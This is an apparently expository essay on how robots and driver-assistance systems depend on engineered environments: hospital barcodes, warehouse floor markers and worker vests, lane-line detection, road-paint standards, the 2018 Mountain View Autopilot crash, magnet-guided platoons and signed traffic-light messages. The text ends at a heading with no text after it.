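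Some clinicians scanned a product after using it, when a safety alert would come too late. Training helped, but after a few months people went back to their old habits. Interviewees also worried that staff would trust a wristband's barcode even when the wristband was on the wrong patient.

One interviewee said the trust scanned only 5% of the products it bought. It gave priority to items that were expensive, irreplaceable or important for safety. Most devices used in patient care, such as syringes and oxygen tubing, arrived without a suitable barcode.

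Partial scanning is a particular danger with implants. If surgeons scan most of them, the record looks complete. When a manufacturer recalls a faulty implant, a hospital searching the record may miss a patient whose implant nobody scanned. An interviewee from another organisation described the mistake of concluding from a lack of scans that a hospital never uses a product: "we've never scanned it, it doesn't mean we don't use it".

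The codes also went out of date because suppliers changed product numbers unexpectedly and hospital locations changed without anyone telling the Scan4Safety team. Several projects stopped for lack of money after the national programme ended. Lichtner and colleagues recommend paying for continual updates and for audits that look for missing data. Their interviewees included only two surgeons and two nurses, and they did not count errors, so the study is better evidence of how scanning goes wrong than of how often it does.

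### Codes on a warehouse floor

A warehouse can avoid many of these problems by keeping most people away from the codes. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012 (Fortune, 2025), built low robots that drive under shelving units, lift them, and carry them to workers at the edge of the floor. The company opened its first permanent installation in 2006, and by 2011 one site had 1,000 robots. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz write in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (2008) that the "controlled, known environment" greatly simplified the design and made it practical.

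The robots navigate using downward-facing cameras. Installers place fiducial markers on the floor for the cameras to read (Enright and Wurman, 2011, *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems*). Between markers, a robot uses *dead reckoning*, calculating its position from its own movement, such as how far each wheel has turned.

Dead reckoning alone would soon fail because small errors add up. A robot whose heading is off by 1° drifts 17 mm sideways for every metre it travels, or 87 cm over 50 metres. Suppose there is a marker every metre, the camera can read one up to 40 mm off centre, and the robot corrects its position and heading at each marker. If one marker is missing, the robot can still read the next, which it reaches 35 mm off centre, but if two in a row are missing, it is 52 mm off at the third and cannot read it.

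A robot can determine its position from the markers, but not whether a person is in front of it. The robots have obstacle sensors at the front and back, but Kiva's software plans traffic for a floor with only robots and shelves on it. In Fortune (2019), an Amazon worker in Connecticut describes hearing the robots without being able to see where they will come from. The loaded robots there were as tall as a person and moved behind a chain-link fence.

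### When someone has to go in

People still have to go onto the floor when a toy falls off a shelf or the robots get stuck. At one early site, an electrician needed to drive a cherry picker onto the floor to work in the rafters. Staff used Kiva's software to block off the area, and the robots took other routes and kept the orders moving.

Amazon used a similar method for its own workers. Tangermann, a journalist at Futurism, quotes an Amazon Robotics vice president as saying that workers used to mark out the grid cells where they would work. This protected them only while they stayed inside those cells.

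Amazon later introduced a vest with a transmitter for workers. The robots nearest the wearer stop, and others slow down or change their routes. TechCrunch reported that Amazon had sent the vests to more than 25 sites in about a year, and that they supplemented the robots' obstacle sensors, physical barriers and staff training. Amazon says that 25 to 30 people on each shift wear one at one Californian warehouse.

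The vest solves the recognition problem by making the worker detectable, much as a barcode makes a parcel identifiable. It has its own attachment assumption, which is that everyone on the floor is wearing a working vest. If somebody leaves a vest on a shelf, the robots avoid an empty spot and lose a little time. But they receive no signal from a person who has no vest or whose vest has a dead battery. A light curtain stops the machine when its signal disappears, whereas robots that relied only on vests would keep moving as if the floor were empty, unless the software also stopped them whenever a vest unexpectedly stopped transmitting. The fence and the obstacle sensors are therefore still necessary.

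Entering the floor is also risky work. The Week's *Amazon creates ‘anti-robot vests’ to protect workers from droid collisions* cites the US Department of Labor as saying that most accidents between people and robots occur in non-routine conditions, such as maintenance.

### Robots that share the floor

Newer robots work without the fence. Amazon announced one, Proteus, in 2022 and planned to use it first in areas where workers move heavy carts (Fortune, 2022). By 2025 the company was designing and building machines to work side by side with people at a centre near Boston. Other firms had such robots earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *What’s Going on With Amazon’s “High-Tech” Warehouse Robots?* contrasted Kiva's highly structured floors with the ordinary ones where competitors' mobile robots were already in commercial use.

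Many such robots, including those of the Danish maker MiR, carry safety laser scanners. A scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and uses the reflected light to measure the distance to surrounding objects. If anything enters a set zone, the robot stops, so the scanner acts like a light curtain that moves with the robot.

The zone has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels 0.45 metres before it starts to brake. If it then slows by 1.5 metres per second each second, it needs another 0.75 metres to stop. The zone must therefore extend at least 1.2 metres ahead, and further if people may walk towards the robot.

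The scanner usually covers a single flat plane near the floor, so it can detect a worker's ankles but may miss a tabletop that sticks out above the beam. Horswill had to exclude the same kind of object for his robot Polly. Warehouses therefore still need either rules about what may hang over the robots' paths or robots with additional sensors.

Workers don't always trust these systems. Fortune (2024) reports that Amazon employees said they weren't confident that an approaching robot had detected them, and that the company then gave its puck-shaped mobile robots "eyes" that appear to look up at people. The eyes don't improve detection, though they may reassure people.

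### Who keeps it working

All of these systems depend on continual work by people. WarehouseAutomation.ca's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* describes an "amnesty technician" at an Amazon warehouse who keeps the floor clear so that the robots can keep moving. MiR's *Periodic maintenance tasks for operators* tells customers to check the laser scanners every week for cracks and scratches. For hospitals, the CDC lists trained staff, well-designed wristbands, sufficient supplies, and working printers, batteries and wireless networks.

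A bench test fixes such conditions or varies them on purpose, so it can't show how often they will hold after three years of use. The reliability of an installed system can therefore change while its markers and software stay the same. One of the hospital groups that Koppel and colleagues studied had to replace the batteries in all its machines. Staff had seen some batteries fail and kept the rest charging continually, which wore them out faster.

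Neglect is easier to notice in a warehouse than in a hospital. When a box falls in the robots' path or a scanner gets scratched, a robot stops, orders fall behind and somebody comes to fix it. In a hospital, scanning a spare wristband on the cart instead of the one on the patient makes the medicine round faster, and the computer still records a correct scan. Managers can't detect this from the log, so someone has to walk the wards and look.

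## Road tests and a crash investigation: lane markings

Road agencies maintain an engineered environment far larger than any warehouse. Painted lines mark the lanes, and a camera system can find them with a short hand-written rule. But the paint is exposed to traffic, rain and snow for years, and the agencies chose its width and pattern for human drivers.

### What counts as a lane line

On most main roads, a lane line is a bright stripe of known width on darker, flat ground. It runs roughly parallel to another line one lane away and bends only gently. These properties involve only brightness and geometry, so a program can test for them without any other information about roads.

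GOLD, which Alberto Broggi's group at the University of Parma developed in the 1990s, worked this way. Bertozzi and Broggi (1998) report in *GOLD* that it found the lane ten times a second and that they tested it over more than 3,000 km at up to 80 km/h. *Experiments in Robotics for Intelligent Road Vehicles*, by Bertozzi, Broggi and colleagues, describes a later version in enough detail to follow each step.

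The program starts by redrawing the photograph as a view from above. Take a camera at height h that looks straight ahead along a flat road, with a focal length of f pixels. A point on the road Z metres ahead and X metres to the side appears x pixels to the side of the image's centre and y pixels below the horizon, where

x = f X / Z, y = f h / Z.

Rearranging these gives the point's position on the road:

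Z = f h / y, X = h x / y.

With f = 800 and h = 1.2 metres, a pixel 96 rows below the horizon shows the road 10 metres ahead, and one 32 rows below shows it 30 metres ahead. A stripe 15 cm wide covers 12 pixels at 10 metres and 4 at 30. In the redrawn view it is 15 cm wide everywhere, and lane lines that converge in the photograph run parallel. This works only if the road is flat, because a pixel gives only a direction and the method calculates distance by assuming a flat road, as Horswill's robot Polly did with a flat floor.

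Next the program searches each row for a dark-bright-dark pattern, in which a pixel is brighter than those a short way to its left and right. This works in both sun and shade because the paint is brighter than the asphalt beside it. As with AprilTags, a single brightness threshold would fail where a shadow falls, because shaded paint can be darker than sunlit asphalt. The edge of the shadow doesn't match the pattern because it is dark on only one side.

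The program links touching bright pixels into chains and simplifies each chain into straight segments. It draws a line between the two ends of a chain, and if the middle of the chain is too far from that line, it splits the chain there and repeats the process on each part. It keeps only the segments that lie within a strip around the lane line from the previous image. It then merges segments that are close together and point the same way, which bridges the gaps in a broken line. Far from the car, the program extends the best candidate with a parabola to allow for bends. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, for example, the lane line is 45 cm to the side of a straight course at a distance of 30 metres.

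Finally, the program compares the left and right lines, which should be nearly parallel, and gives more weight to the clearer one. If one is missing, it uses the other in its place.

The parallel test needs some tolerance because cars pitch. If the nose lifts by half a degree as the driver accelerates, the road moves down the image by about 7 pixels in the example above. A lane 3.6 metres wide then measures 3.36 metres at a true distance of 10 metres and 2.95 metres at 30, so its lines appear to converge by about 1.5°.

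Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich, whose van steered itself along an empty motorway in 1987, used the same definition but relied more on tracking. Their program modelled the road's curvature and the van's motion, predicted where each line would appear in the next image, and searched only there. This saved scarce computing power and kept the program from switching to a crack or a skid mark. However, once a tracking program locks on to the wrong stripe, it tends to keep following it.

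Carnegie Mellon University's RALPH, from 1995, used the brightness pattern across the road instead of picking out separate lines. According to its developer, Dean Pomerleau, in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, RALPH removed the perspective from the image, then added up the brightness of each column to get a profile of the road from left to right. It slid this profile along a stored one, recorded with the car in the middle of the lane, and the shift that gave the best match showed how far the car was from the centre. For bends, RALPH tried several curvatures and kept the one that gave the sharpest profile. Ruts and oil stains also run along the road, so they helped RALPH on roads with poor paint. Jalopnik recounts that Pomerleau gave up on an earlier neural network, ALVINN, to build RALPH, which within months steered as well as ALVINN on local roads.

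### Across America and around Italy

In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took RALPH from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) gives the distance as 2,850 miles (about 4,590 km). RALPH steered for about 98% of it, and the humans steered the rest. They also worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!*.

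In June 1998, the Parma group drove around Italy in ARGO, a car steered by GOLD. The University of Parma's *Statistical analysis of the tour* lists seven legs totalling 1,860 km. GOLD steered for 85.1% to 95.4% of each leg and 91% of the whole distance. Bertozzi, Broggi and Fascioli later put the share at about 95% in *Development and Test of an Intelligent Vehicle Prototype*, but only the last two legs reached that figure. The longest stretch without a handover was 54 km.

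Tunnels caused some of the handovers, and worn or missing lines caused others, especially between Ferrara and Rome. The University of Parma's *Detailed analysis of an hour of automatic driving* describes four interruptions on one evening. Twice, GOLD handed back control and warned the driver, once when the car went through two tunnels and once when something hid the lines at the end of an overtaking manoeuvre. The other two times, the road had no lines and the people in the car switched the system off themselves.

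The percentage of driving done automatically is a poor measure of safety, because most motorway driving is easy. In 2015 an Audi fitted with cameras, radar and lasers by the supplier Delphi crossed the United States with 99% of the driving done automatically, according to Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip with almost no hands*. More recently The Drive reported the same percentage for an old Toyota Prius with a $1,000 add-on device. These machines did more than steer, and their technology was far better than RALPH's, but their percentage was only one point higher. A more useful measure would be how often the machine makes an error that it fails to detect.

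As of 2026, GOLD and RALPH are obsolete, and new cars find lanes with neural networks. A network can output the lane lines, a path for the car, or both. It handles shadows and missing dashes better than a brightness filter does, partly because it can also use kerbs, barriers and other traffic. Many cars combine its output with detailed maps. Hand-written rules still play a supporting role, such as checking that a lane's width is plausible. The written definition of a lane line now applies mainly to the paint, since road agencies still specify its width, colour and spacing.

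### Paint, rain and low sun

Researchers can't find out how much contrast a trained network needs by looking inside it, so they drive cameras past markings in different conditions. One of the main American studies, from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), investigated what makes machine detection reliable (described in Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight*). In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) summarise the study's results and add their own tests in Texas and Minnesota.

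In the NCHRP study, a contrast ratio of 2.5 between marking and road was enough for reliable detection in most conditions. Sun glare reduced the camera's confidence more than any other factor. Glare lowers the contrast ratio because it adds brightness to both the marking and the road. If the paint has a brightness of 180 and the asphalt 60, their ratio is 3. If glare adds 200 to each, the ratio drops to about 1.5 (380 to 260).

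Pike and colleagues also cite a study by Lundkvist and Fors of systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane. The systems worked 99% of the time on dry main roads, by day and at night. They worked 92% of the time in rain at night, and only 50% of the time against an extremely low sun.

At night the camera depends on *retroreflectivity*, the marking's ability to send headlight beams back towards the car. Tiny glass beads in the paint return the light, and a film of water over them weakens the effect. Retroreflectivity is measured in millicandelas per square metre per lux, or how bright the marking looks for a given amount of light falling on it. Pike, Clear and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings*, tested markings in continuous rain at night. Detection depended on a combination of wet retroreflectivity and the marking's ordinary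 brightness, even when other headlights dazzled the camera.

The reading alone does not determine whether a camera detects a marking. In a study by Carlson and Poorsartep, the camera did best on centre lines with values between 50 and 225, and worst on markings with values between 50 and 75. These ranges overlap, so something else must have mattered too, such as old lines, sealed cracks or the angle of the sun.

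The evidence on whether wider lines help cameras is mixed. Some earlier tests found that cameras detected six-inch (15 cm) lines better than four-inch (10 cm) ones, especially in poor visibility. When Pike and colleagues tested both widths on a closed course in Texas, they were surprised to find that the wider lines did about as well as the narrower ones at night and worse by day. On roads around Minneapolis, the camera's confidence was slightly higher for six-inch lines, but the difference was not statistically significant. At a third site, the camera detected new six-inch lines from farther away than old four-inch ones, but the lines differed in age as well as width. Repainting an old line at the same four-inch width also improved detection substantially. Fresh paint probably matters more than extra width, though Pike and colleagues still recommend six-inch lines to help keep detection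 reliable as the paint ages.

The amount of paint along a broken line has a clearer effect. Minnesota painted 10-foot stripes with 40-foot gaps, but in the closed-course tests a 30-foot gap worked better by day and at night. Pike and colleagues recommend 12.5-foot stripes with 37.5-foot gaps. The pattern would still repeat every 50 feet, but paint would cover a quarter of the line instead of a fifth.

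In a much larger study for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, researchers drove 25,000 km and assessed how well machine vision could interpret more than 8 million line segments (Austroads, 2019). Most freeways and highways could support lane-keeping, particularly where the lines were good. Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* (2020) reports that contrast is critical and that line width, lane width and continuity also affect detection. It estimates that better lines would bring safety benefits worth 3.28 times their cost.

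### Production cars on real roads

Keeping a car in its lane takes more than detecting the lines. Pike and colleagues also drove a Ford Explorer, a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota RAV4 and a Toyota 4Runner, all 2022 models, through the Minneapolis test areas. The different patterns of broken line had changed the camera scores but made no visible difference to the driving. Poor paint caused some loss of tracking. At two sites the RAV4 detected the lines so poorly that the driver had to steer to stay in the lane.

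Most of the unwanted behaviour happened where a lane opened beside the car, at ramps and turning bays. The line on that side often stopped or curved away, and the cars drifted towards the opening or drove into it. At one interchange, the Ford and the Tesla followed a broken line onto the left-hand roadway. Where Interstate 94 splits beside a pavement test track, the Tesla followed the edge line and started to exit left towards barriers. The RAV4 also started to leave the road there, and the driver had to take over.

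Pike and colleagues used a separate camera system to record the test car's position in the lane. They found that cars held their position significantly better at exit ramps with a dotted line across the opening, but found no significant effect at left-turn bays. Some cars drifted even with the dotted line.

Tests elsewhere found that systems missed lines as well as following wrong ones. iMOVE Australia (2020) summarises a trial in which seven production cars covered 5,500 km of Queensland motorway. Emergency bays, dashed lines, temporary roadworks markers and irregular pavement made lane-keeping switch off. An attentive driver can take over when that happens, but when a car follows the wrong line, the system may stay on and give no warning.

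In a 2020 test over 4,000 miles by the American motoring organisation AAA, driver-assistance systems had a problem of some kind about every 8 miles, and lane-keeping accounted for 73% of the recorded events (Electronic Design, *AAA Testing Finds Level 2 ADAS Has “Some Type of Issue”*, 2020). In a later test, drivers took five newer cars an average of 342 miles each, on routes and at times chosen for heavy traffic (AAA, 2025). They recorded 533 events, or one every 3.2 miles, and had to intervene in 451 of them. These events also include bad braking and other faults unrelated to lane markings, and the 2020 cars did not drive mainly in congestion, so the two tests do not show that the technology got worse.

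AAA reports that hands-free systems had an event every 7.2 miles, compared with every 2.3 miles for hands-on systems. The hands-free systems also prompted drivers to take the wheel again every 5.5 miles, so some of their advantage may come from handing over control before something goes wrong.

### Rules for the paint

The US Federal Highway Administration sets national standards for road markings in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. The eleventh edition, published in December 2023, was the first to include a part on automated vehicles. Part 5, as it is numbered, gives road agencies advice but no requirements.

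The 2020 draft of the new edition would have required six-inch lines on freeways and on all other roads with speed limits above 40 mph. According to Pike and colleagues, agencies objected to the cost, and some warned that they might stop painting lines on roads where the manual does not require any. The final edition keeps four inches as the minimum and mentions the benefits of six. It requires a dotted line across exit ramps but leaves it optional at entrance ramps. States had until January 2026 to adopt the edition or an equivalent of their own.

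A separate 2022 rule requires agencies to have a method for keeping the retroreflectivity of lines at or above 50 units in dry conditions on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The rule gave agencies until September 2026 to put the method in place and lets them exclude roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day.

This minimum is lower than the levels researchers have suggested for cameras. Lundkvist and Fors proposed at least 70 units on a dry road and 20 on a wet one. The European Road Assessment Programme (EuroRAP) recommended 150 and 35. By these standards, a line can satisfy the American rule and still be too dull for cameras to detect reliably. The rule also sets no minimum for wet roads.

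Agencies can check such a requirement without closing the road. The Florida Department of Transportation describes vehicles that measure retroreflectivity at highway speed and also record the contrast, colour and type of each line. A line found to be bright enough on a dry night in May could still be invisible against a low sun in November, or a camera could assign it to the wrong lane.

### The Mountain View crash

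On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot system steering and controlling the speed. An exit lane split off to the left. The car steered into the *gore area*, the paved triangle between the diverging lanes where traffic should not drive, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died.

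*Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, describes the seconds before the crash. Seven seconds before impact, roughly 200 metres from the barrier, the car began to steer left. Four seconds before impact, it was no longer following the vehicle ahead. One second later, it began to accelerate from 62 mph, presumably because the road ahead now appeared clear and Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph.

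The line on the car's left, which was also the right-hand edge of the gore, was worn, and the line on the far side of the gore was clearer. The camera system most likely lost the worn line and took the clearer one as the left edge of the lane.

A gore can fit the written definition of a lane well, because it has a bright stripe on each side and dark, flat pavement between them. If the two stripes diverge at 2°, they are 3.6 metres apart, an ordinary lane's width, after about 100 metres. A test for parallel stripes that tolerates the 1.5° error caused by a slight rise of the car's nose has little margin for rejecting them. Tracking does not help much either. At 62 mph and ten images a second, the diverging stripe moves only about 10 cm sideways between images, so each new position looks like a small change from the last. Autopilot did not run GOLD's rules, but modern systems can have the same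 problem. Pike and colleagues found that a car could drive along a gore if it got in and could track the lines on both sides. The 4Runner's system also let the driver switch it on there.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore "due to system limitations", together with the driver's failure to respond. It does not list worn paint as a cause. That seems right, because lines wear on every road, and a system that relies on them has to detect when it has lost one. Repainting the line might well have prevented this crash, but it would not have fixed the weakness in the software.

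The software had other chances to avoid the collision. It could have detected that the supposed lane had changed width, used a map to identify the split, or alerted the driver when the old line disappeared, but instead the car sped up. IIHS adds that its test drives of a Tesla Model S suggested that lane markings and seams in the road could cause Autopilot to make errors. Six months before the crash, a Model S on Autopilot had hit a lane divider in a similar crash in Hayward, California.

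Supervision also failed. The NTSB concluded that a game on Huang's phone had probably distracted him, that he relied too much on Autopilot, and that the car's ineffective monitoring had made it easier for him to stop paying attention. A driver watching the road would have had several seconds to steer back, as Huang had done there before. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same area days before the crash, and that Huang had told relatives this had happened there several times.

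These repeated errors show why an average failure rate can be misleading. Autopilot may have handled thousands of other exits correctly, but someone who commutes past one split where it fails faces the same error every morning. The errors Huang caught did not appear in crash statistics.

The barrier had a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to absorb the force of an impact, but an earlier collision had crushed it. A state road worker had photographed the damage three days before Huang's crash, according to a separate NTSB report. NTSB found that the California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage and that the state's transport department was slow to repair such equipment. The damaged attenuator made Huang's injuries worse but did not contribute to the car leaving its lane.

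### A line without a code

A barcode reader can usually detect a misread bar because most patterns are invalid. But a lane-detection program accepts almost any bright stripe of about the right width as a lane line, so it can't detect its error when it mistakes a strip of wet road shining between two dark ruts for one.

A lane line also has no identifying number. Any two AprilTags in a set differ in several cells, while the left edges of adjacent lanes can be marked with identical stripes, a Hamming distance of zero. A sharper camera and brighter paint make both lines easier to find, but they do not show which one belongs to the car's lane. At Mountain View the clearer line was real paint in its proper place, so a detector was correct to report a line there, but the system misinterpreted it.

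Programs make up for the missing code with indirect evidence, such as the distance to the other line, the position in the last image and the movement of other cars. These checks catch many mistakes, but they are not independent. At a split, the wrong line can be the right distance from another line, continue smoothly from the previous image, and even have a car ahead following it to the exit. A map is a more independent check if it is up to date and the car can locate itself to within less than a lane's width.

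Road markings carry a little information in their colour and in whether they are solid, broken or dotted. Pike and colleagues recommend painting chevrons in long, wide gores so that a system would disengage there instead of following the lines on either side. The chevrons make a gore look different from a lane, just as a code designer makes valid patterns easy to tell apart. But road markings use so few patterns that damage can turn one into another. A solid line that has worn away in patches looks like a broken one, and a ramp whose dotted line has worn off looks like a ramp that never had one.

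Engineers could paint a real code by varying the lengths of the stripes. But a camera with a 60-metre view would see only about five stripes of the usual American pattern, so long and short stripes would give just 32 combinations. Setting aside half of these to detect any single misread stripe would leave 16 for numbering lanes. The car in front would also often hide some of the stripes. Magnets buried in the road avoid this problem because a car passing over them can read bits encoded in their north and south poles, but they need a different sensor and a different kind of road.

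## Road trials: dedicated lanes and roadside signals

In August 1997, eight Buick LeSabres followed a line of coded magnets buried along 7.5 miles (12 km) of Interstate 15 in San Diego while computers steered, accelerated and braked (ScienceBlog, 1997). The National Automated Highway System Consortium staged the event. According to Menzies's *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*, the US Department of Transportation had set up the consortium of nine companies, universities and other organisations because Congress wanted a prototype automated highway by 1997.

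### Steering by magnets

*Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, from California PATH, the research programme that designed the cars' controls, explains the steering. The magnets lay 4 feet (1.2 metres) apart along the centre of the lane, or almost 10,000 for the whole route. Sensors under the front and rear bumpers measured the magnetic field. A program removed the background magnetism, compared the result with a stored map of the field around one magnet, and calculated how far the car was from the centre of the lane.

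For an idealised upright magnet, this takes one formula. When a sensor at height z passes the magnet at a sideways distance y, the sideways and vertical parts of the field have the ratio

B_y / B_z = 3yz / (2z² − y²).

With the sensor 20 cm above the magnet, the ratio of the horizontal field to the vertical field is 0.39 at 5 cm to the side and 0.86 at 10 cm. The ratio doesn't depend on the magnet's strength. Turning the magnet upside down reverses both parts of the field, which leaves the ratio unchanged but flips the sign of the vertical part. Each magnet can therefore supply a position and one bit. PATH used the bits to encode bends ahead, mileposts, entrances and exits. At 65 mph a car passes about 24 magnets a second.

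PATH reports that the steering error was less than three inches (7.6 cm) and that the system worked equally well in rain, snow and poor visibility. The system's assumptions about the road are also easy to check, because a survey car can drive over the magnets and record any that are missing, weak or out of line.

Each car used radar, not the magnets, to measure the gap to the car in front, and received the speed and acceleration of that car and of the leading car by radio. The control system updated the throttle and brakes 50 times a second. It held the gap at 6.5 metres, to within 10 cm when cruising and 20 cm when speeding up or slowing down. If the radio failed, some of the gaps widened to as much as 15 metres.

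The short gaps were meant to fit more traffic on the road. Eight cars about 5 metres long, seven gaps of 6.5 metres and 60 metres of space before the next group take up 146 metres. At 65 mph, that makes about 5,700 cars an hour in one lane. PATH reduced this by a quarter, to 4,300, to allow for cars entering and leaving, compared with about 2,000 for human drivers.

Nobody entered or left during the demonstration, because the lanes had no ramps along the way. Government Technology notes that the stretch was closed to other traffic at midday, so the assumption that no one else was on the road held. Four days of rides showed that the system could work, but not how rarely it would fail. Showing with 95% confidence that it failed less than once in a million miles would have required about 400,000 runs without a failure.

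### Why the programme ended

Other cars at the same event relied less on special road equipment. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration*, which describes the scenario that Carnegie Mellon University led, lists camera-based road following alongside magnets and a radar-reflective strip. A car that steered by camera could use any road with decent markings, even one without magnets.

The Department of Transportation stopped funding the consortium soon afterwards, and the committee that reviewed the programme agreed. The money went to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative. Its first large grants, totalling $12.7 million, went mainly to projects with truck makers, according to WardsAuto.

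The technology worked well enough in San Diego, but a public system would have needed protected lanes, which cost more to build and would have suited only some major highways. City streets also had no room for the extra cars leaving the automated lanes. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) raised doubts about the fairness, politics and legal liability of reserving lanes. Early on, most drivers would have paid for lanes their own cars couldn't use.

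Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* points out that the law never defined a "fully automated highway system". Engineers had a precise specification for following a magnet, but not for the highway as a whole.

### Codes on road signs

Printing a code on a sign is cheaper than digging up a lane. In 2017 the American manufacturer 3M and Michigan's transport department tested signs at roadworks on Interstate 75 with a code visible to infrared cameras but not to drivers. Such a code can specify exactly which restriction applies, and it has the same protection against misreading as any other fiducial marker.

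A car at highway speed may not be able to read a coded roadside sign in time to stop. Suppose the sign is 75 cm wide and filled by an AprilTag that is ten cells across, including its white margin. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels that needs three pixels per cell can read the tag from up to 50 metres away. At 65 mph the car covers that distance in 1.7 seconds, but it needs about 120 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The sign therefore has to stand well ahead of the hazard, as ordinary warning signs do.

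Anyone could copy the code, and adding a digital signature would make it harder to read. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, which need a grid of 23 by 23 cells before any other data is added. With a border, the cells shrink to 3 cm and the reading range falls to 20 metres. If the signed text includes the sign's coordinates, a car can reject a copy put up on another road, but not a genuine sign that the road crew forgot to take down when the work finished.

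### How a traffic light sends its colour

A radio message avoids the problem of small cells. A *vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) signal* is a message between a vehicle and roadside equipment. A traffic light usually broadcasts two kinds of V2I signal.

The *map message* describes each lane of the junction as a chain of points and lists the turns allowed from that lane. It assigns each turn to a numbered *signal group*, a set of lamps that always change together. The *signal phase and timing message*, which the roadside unit typically sends ten times a second, gives each group's current colour and the earliest and latest times it can change.

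A car approaching in lane 2 and going straight on might find in the map that signal group 4 controls this movement. It then looks up group 4 in the timing message and finds that the light is green and will stay green until at least 14:05:20.

The sender's computer signs each message by condensing it into a short number and combining that number with a secret key. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, which comes with a certificate from an authority that the car's maker trusts. If someone changes even one bit of the message, the check fails. Each message also contains its time and junction number, so a recording is of little use to an attacker. A signed QR code lacks this protection against copying.

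### "Do not enter on red", written twice

Let L(t) be the true colour, at time t, of the light that controls the car's movement. The requirement is

the car crosses the stop line at time t ⇒ L(t) ≠ red.

A camera program f has to work out the colour from an image J. The proof needs the conformance condition

L(t) = red ⇒ f(J) = red, for every image J that the camera could take at time t.

Traffic lights are much easier to define than pedestrians, because road agencies standardise their colours and shapes, and a detailed map can show the program where to look. But the program must also handle a red light with a low sun behind it, one half hidden by a lorry, one with some of its lamps broken, and a green light beside a red one for the next lane. Nobody has written a rule that covers all these cases, so developers use learned detectors and measure how often they fail.

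With messages, the program can use a rule about numbers. Let e be the earliest time at which green can end, Y the shortest yellow phase, and ε the largest possible difference between the car's clock and the traffic light's. The car may cross at time t only if it has a valid message giving green for its signal group and

t < e + Y − ε.

When the car's clock reads t < e + Y − ε, the traffic light's clock reads at most t + ε, which is less than e + Y. The light can't be red yet, because green lasts at least until e and yellow lasts at least Y after that. For example, if green lasts until at least 14:05:20, yellow lasts three seconds and the clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, the car can cross until its clock reads 14:05:22.9.

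The car must also decide while it can still stop. At 50 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking as before, it needs 31 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds without braking. At that distance from the line, it must either have a message that covers the next 2.2 seconds or start braking. The car stops if the radio link fails before that point, but if the link fails later, the car already has the information it needs.

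This proof doesn't mention images at all, but it relies on other things:

| What the proof relies on | How it can fail | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The unit reports green while the lamps show red | A monitor that compares the message with the current in the lamps |
| Clock | The car's clock is two seconds slow | Comparison with satellite time |
| Map | Roadworks have moved the turning lane | A new survey after every change |
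| Car's position | An error of three metres puts the car in the next lane | A second source of position, such as coded magnets |
| Radio link | A lorry blocks the signal | No fresh message arrives, so the car brakes |

The signature covers only part of the first row, because it shows which unit sent the message but not whether the message is true. The unit could fail in the same way as the track circuit near Fort Totten, which reported an occupied section as empty. The map and position rows are a new form of the attachment assumption, because a correct message applied to the wrong lane is as dangerous as a label on the wrong parcel.

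Still, a technician can test most of these assumptions with a clock, a surveying instrument and a voltmeter, which is an improvement over having to define every image of a red light.

### National programmes

Japan's government wants to adapt its roads for automated driving. In DIGITAL X's *自動運転×道路に関する国土交通省の取り組み【第2回】* (2026), Takeshita, an official in the transport ministry's road bureau, describes linking vehicles with infrastructure as a way to make automated driving possible and improve safety. The ministry's plans from June 2026 include technical standards for roadside equipment, guidelines for the layout of road space, and a trial on the Tohoku Expressway that gives automated trucks help in merging and information about the road ahead. A roadside sensor can detect a gap in traffic that a noise barrier may hide from a truck on the slip road.

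The same list of plans begins with a certification scheme for cars that drive mainly by onboard AI, so Japan isn't relying on road infrastructure alone. In *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*, Chiang (2026) describes Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrating systems that combine onboard sensors with cloud data and roadside communication, and calls this "a strategic choice beyond vehicle-only artificial intelligence".

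In 2024 China's government chose 20 cities or groups of cities for "vehicle-road-cloud" pilots, in which roadside cameras and radar send data to cars and to a central computer. A Beijing project that year had a budget of about 9.9 billion yuan for some 6,050 junctions, or about 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) per junction.

In 2024 the US Department of Transportation set a target of equipping a quarter of the signalled junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas with roadside radios by 2028, and 85% by 2036. Cars need receivers too, so if a quarter of junctions and a tenth of cars were equipped, only one in 40 cars approaching a junction would benefit. The equipment can also become obsolete faster than the road. American regulators reserved radio frequencies for one system, then decided in 2020 to replace it with an incompatible one.

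Researchers are still studying reserved lanes. U.S. DOT's *Dedicating Freeway Lanes for Connected and Automated Vehicle* summarises a study of how these lanes would affect traffic if cars used radio to keep shorter gaps, as the Buicks did in San Diego.

These budgets and targets measure how much equipment governments plan to install, not how many crashes it prevents. None of these programmes seems to have as much crash data as driverless taxis on ordinary streets.

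### Driverless cars on ordinary roads

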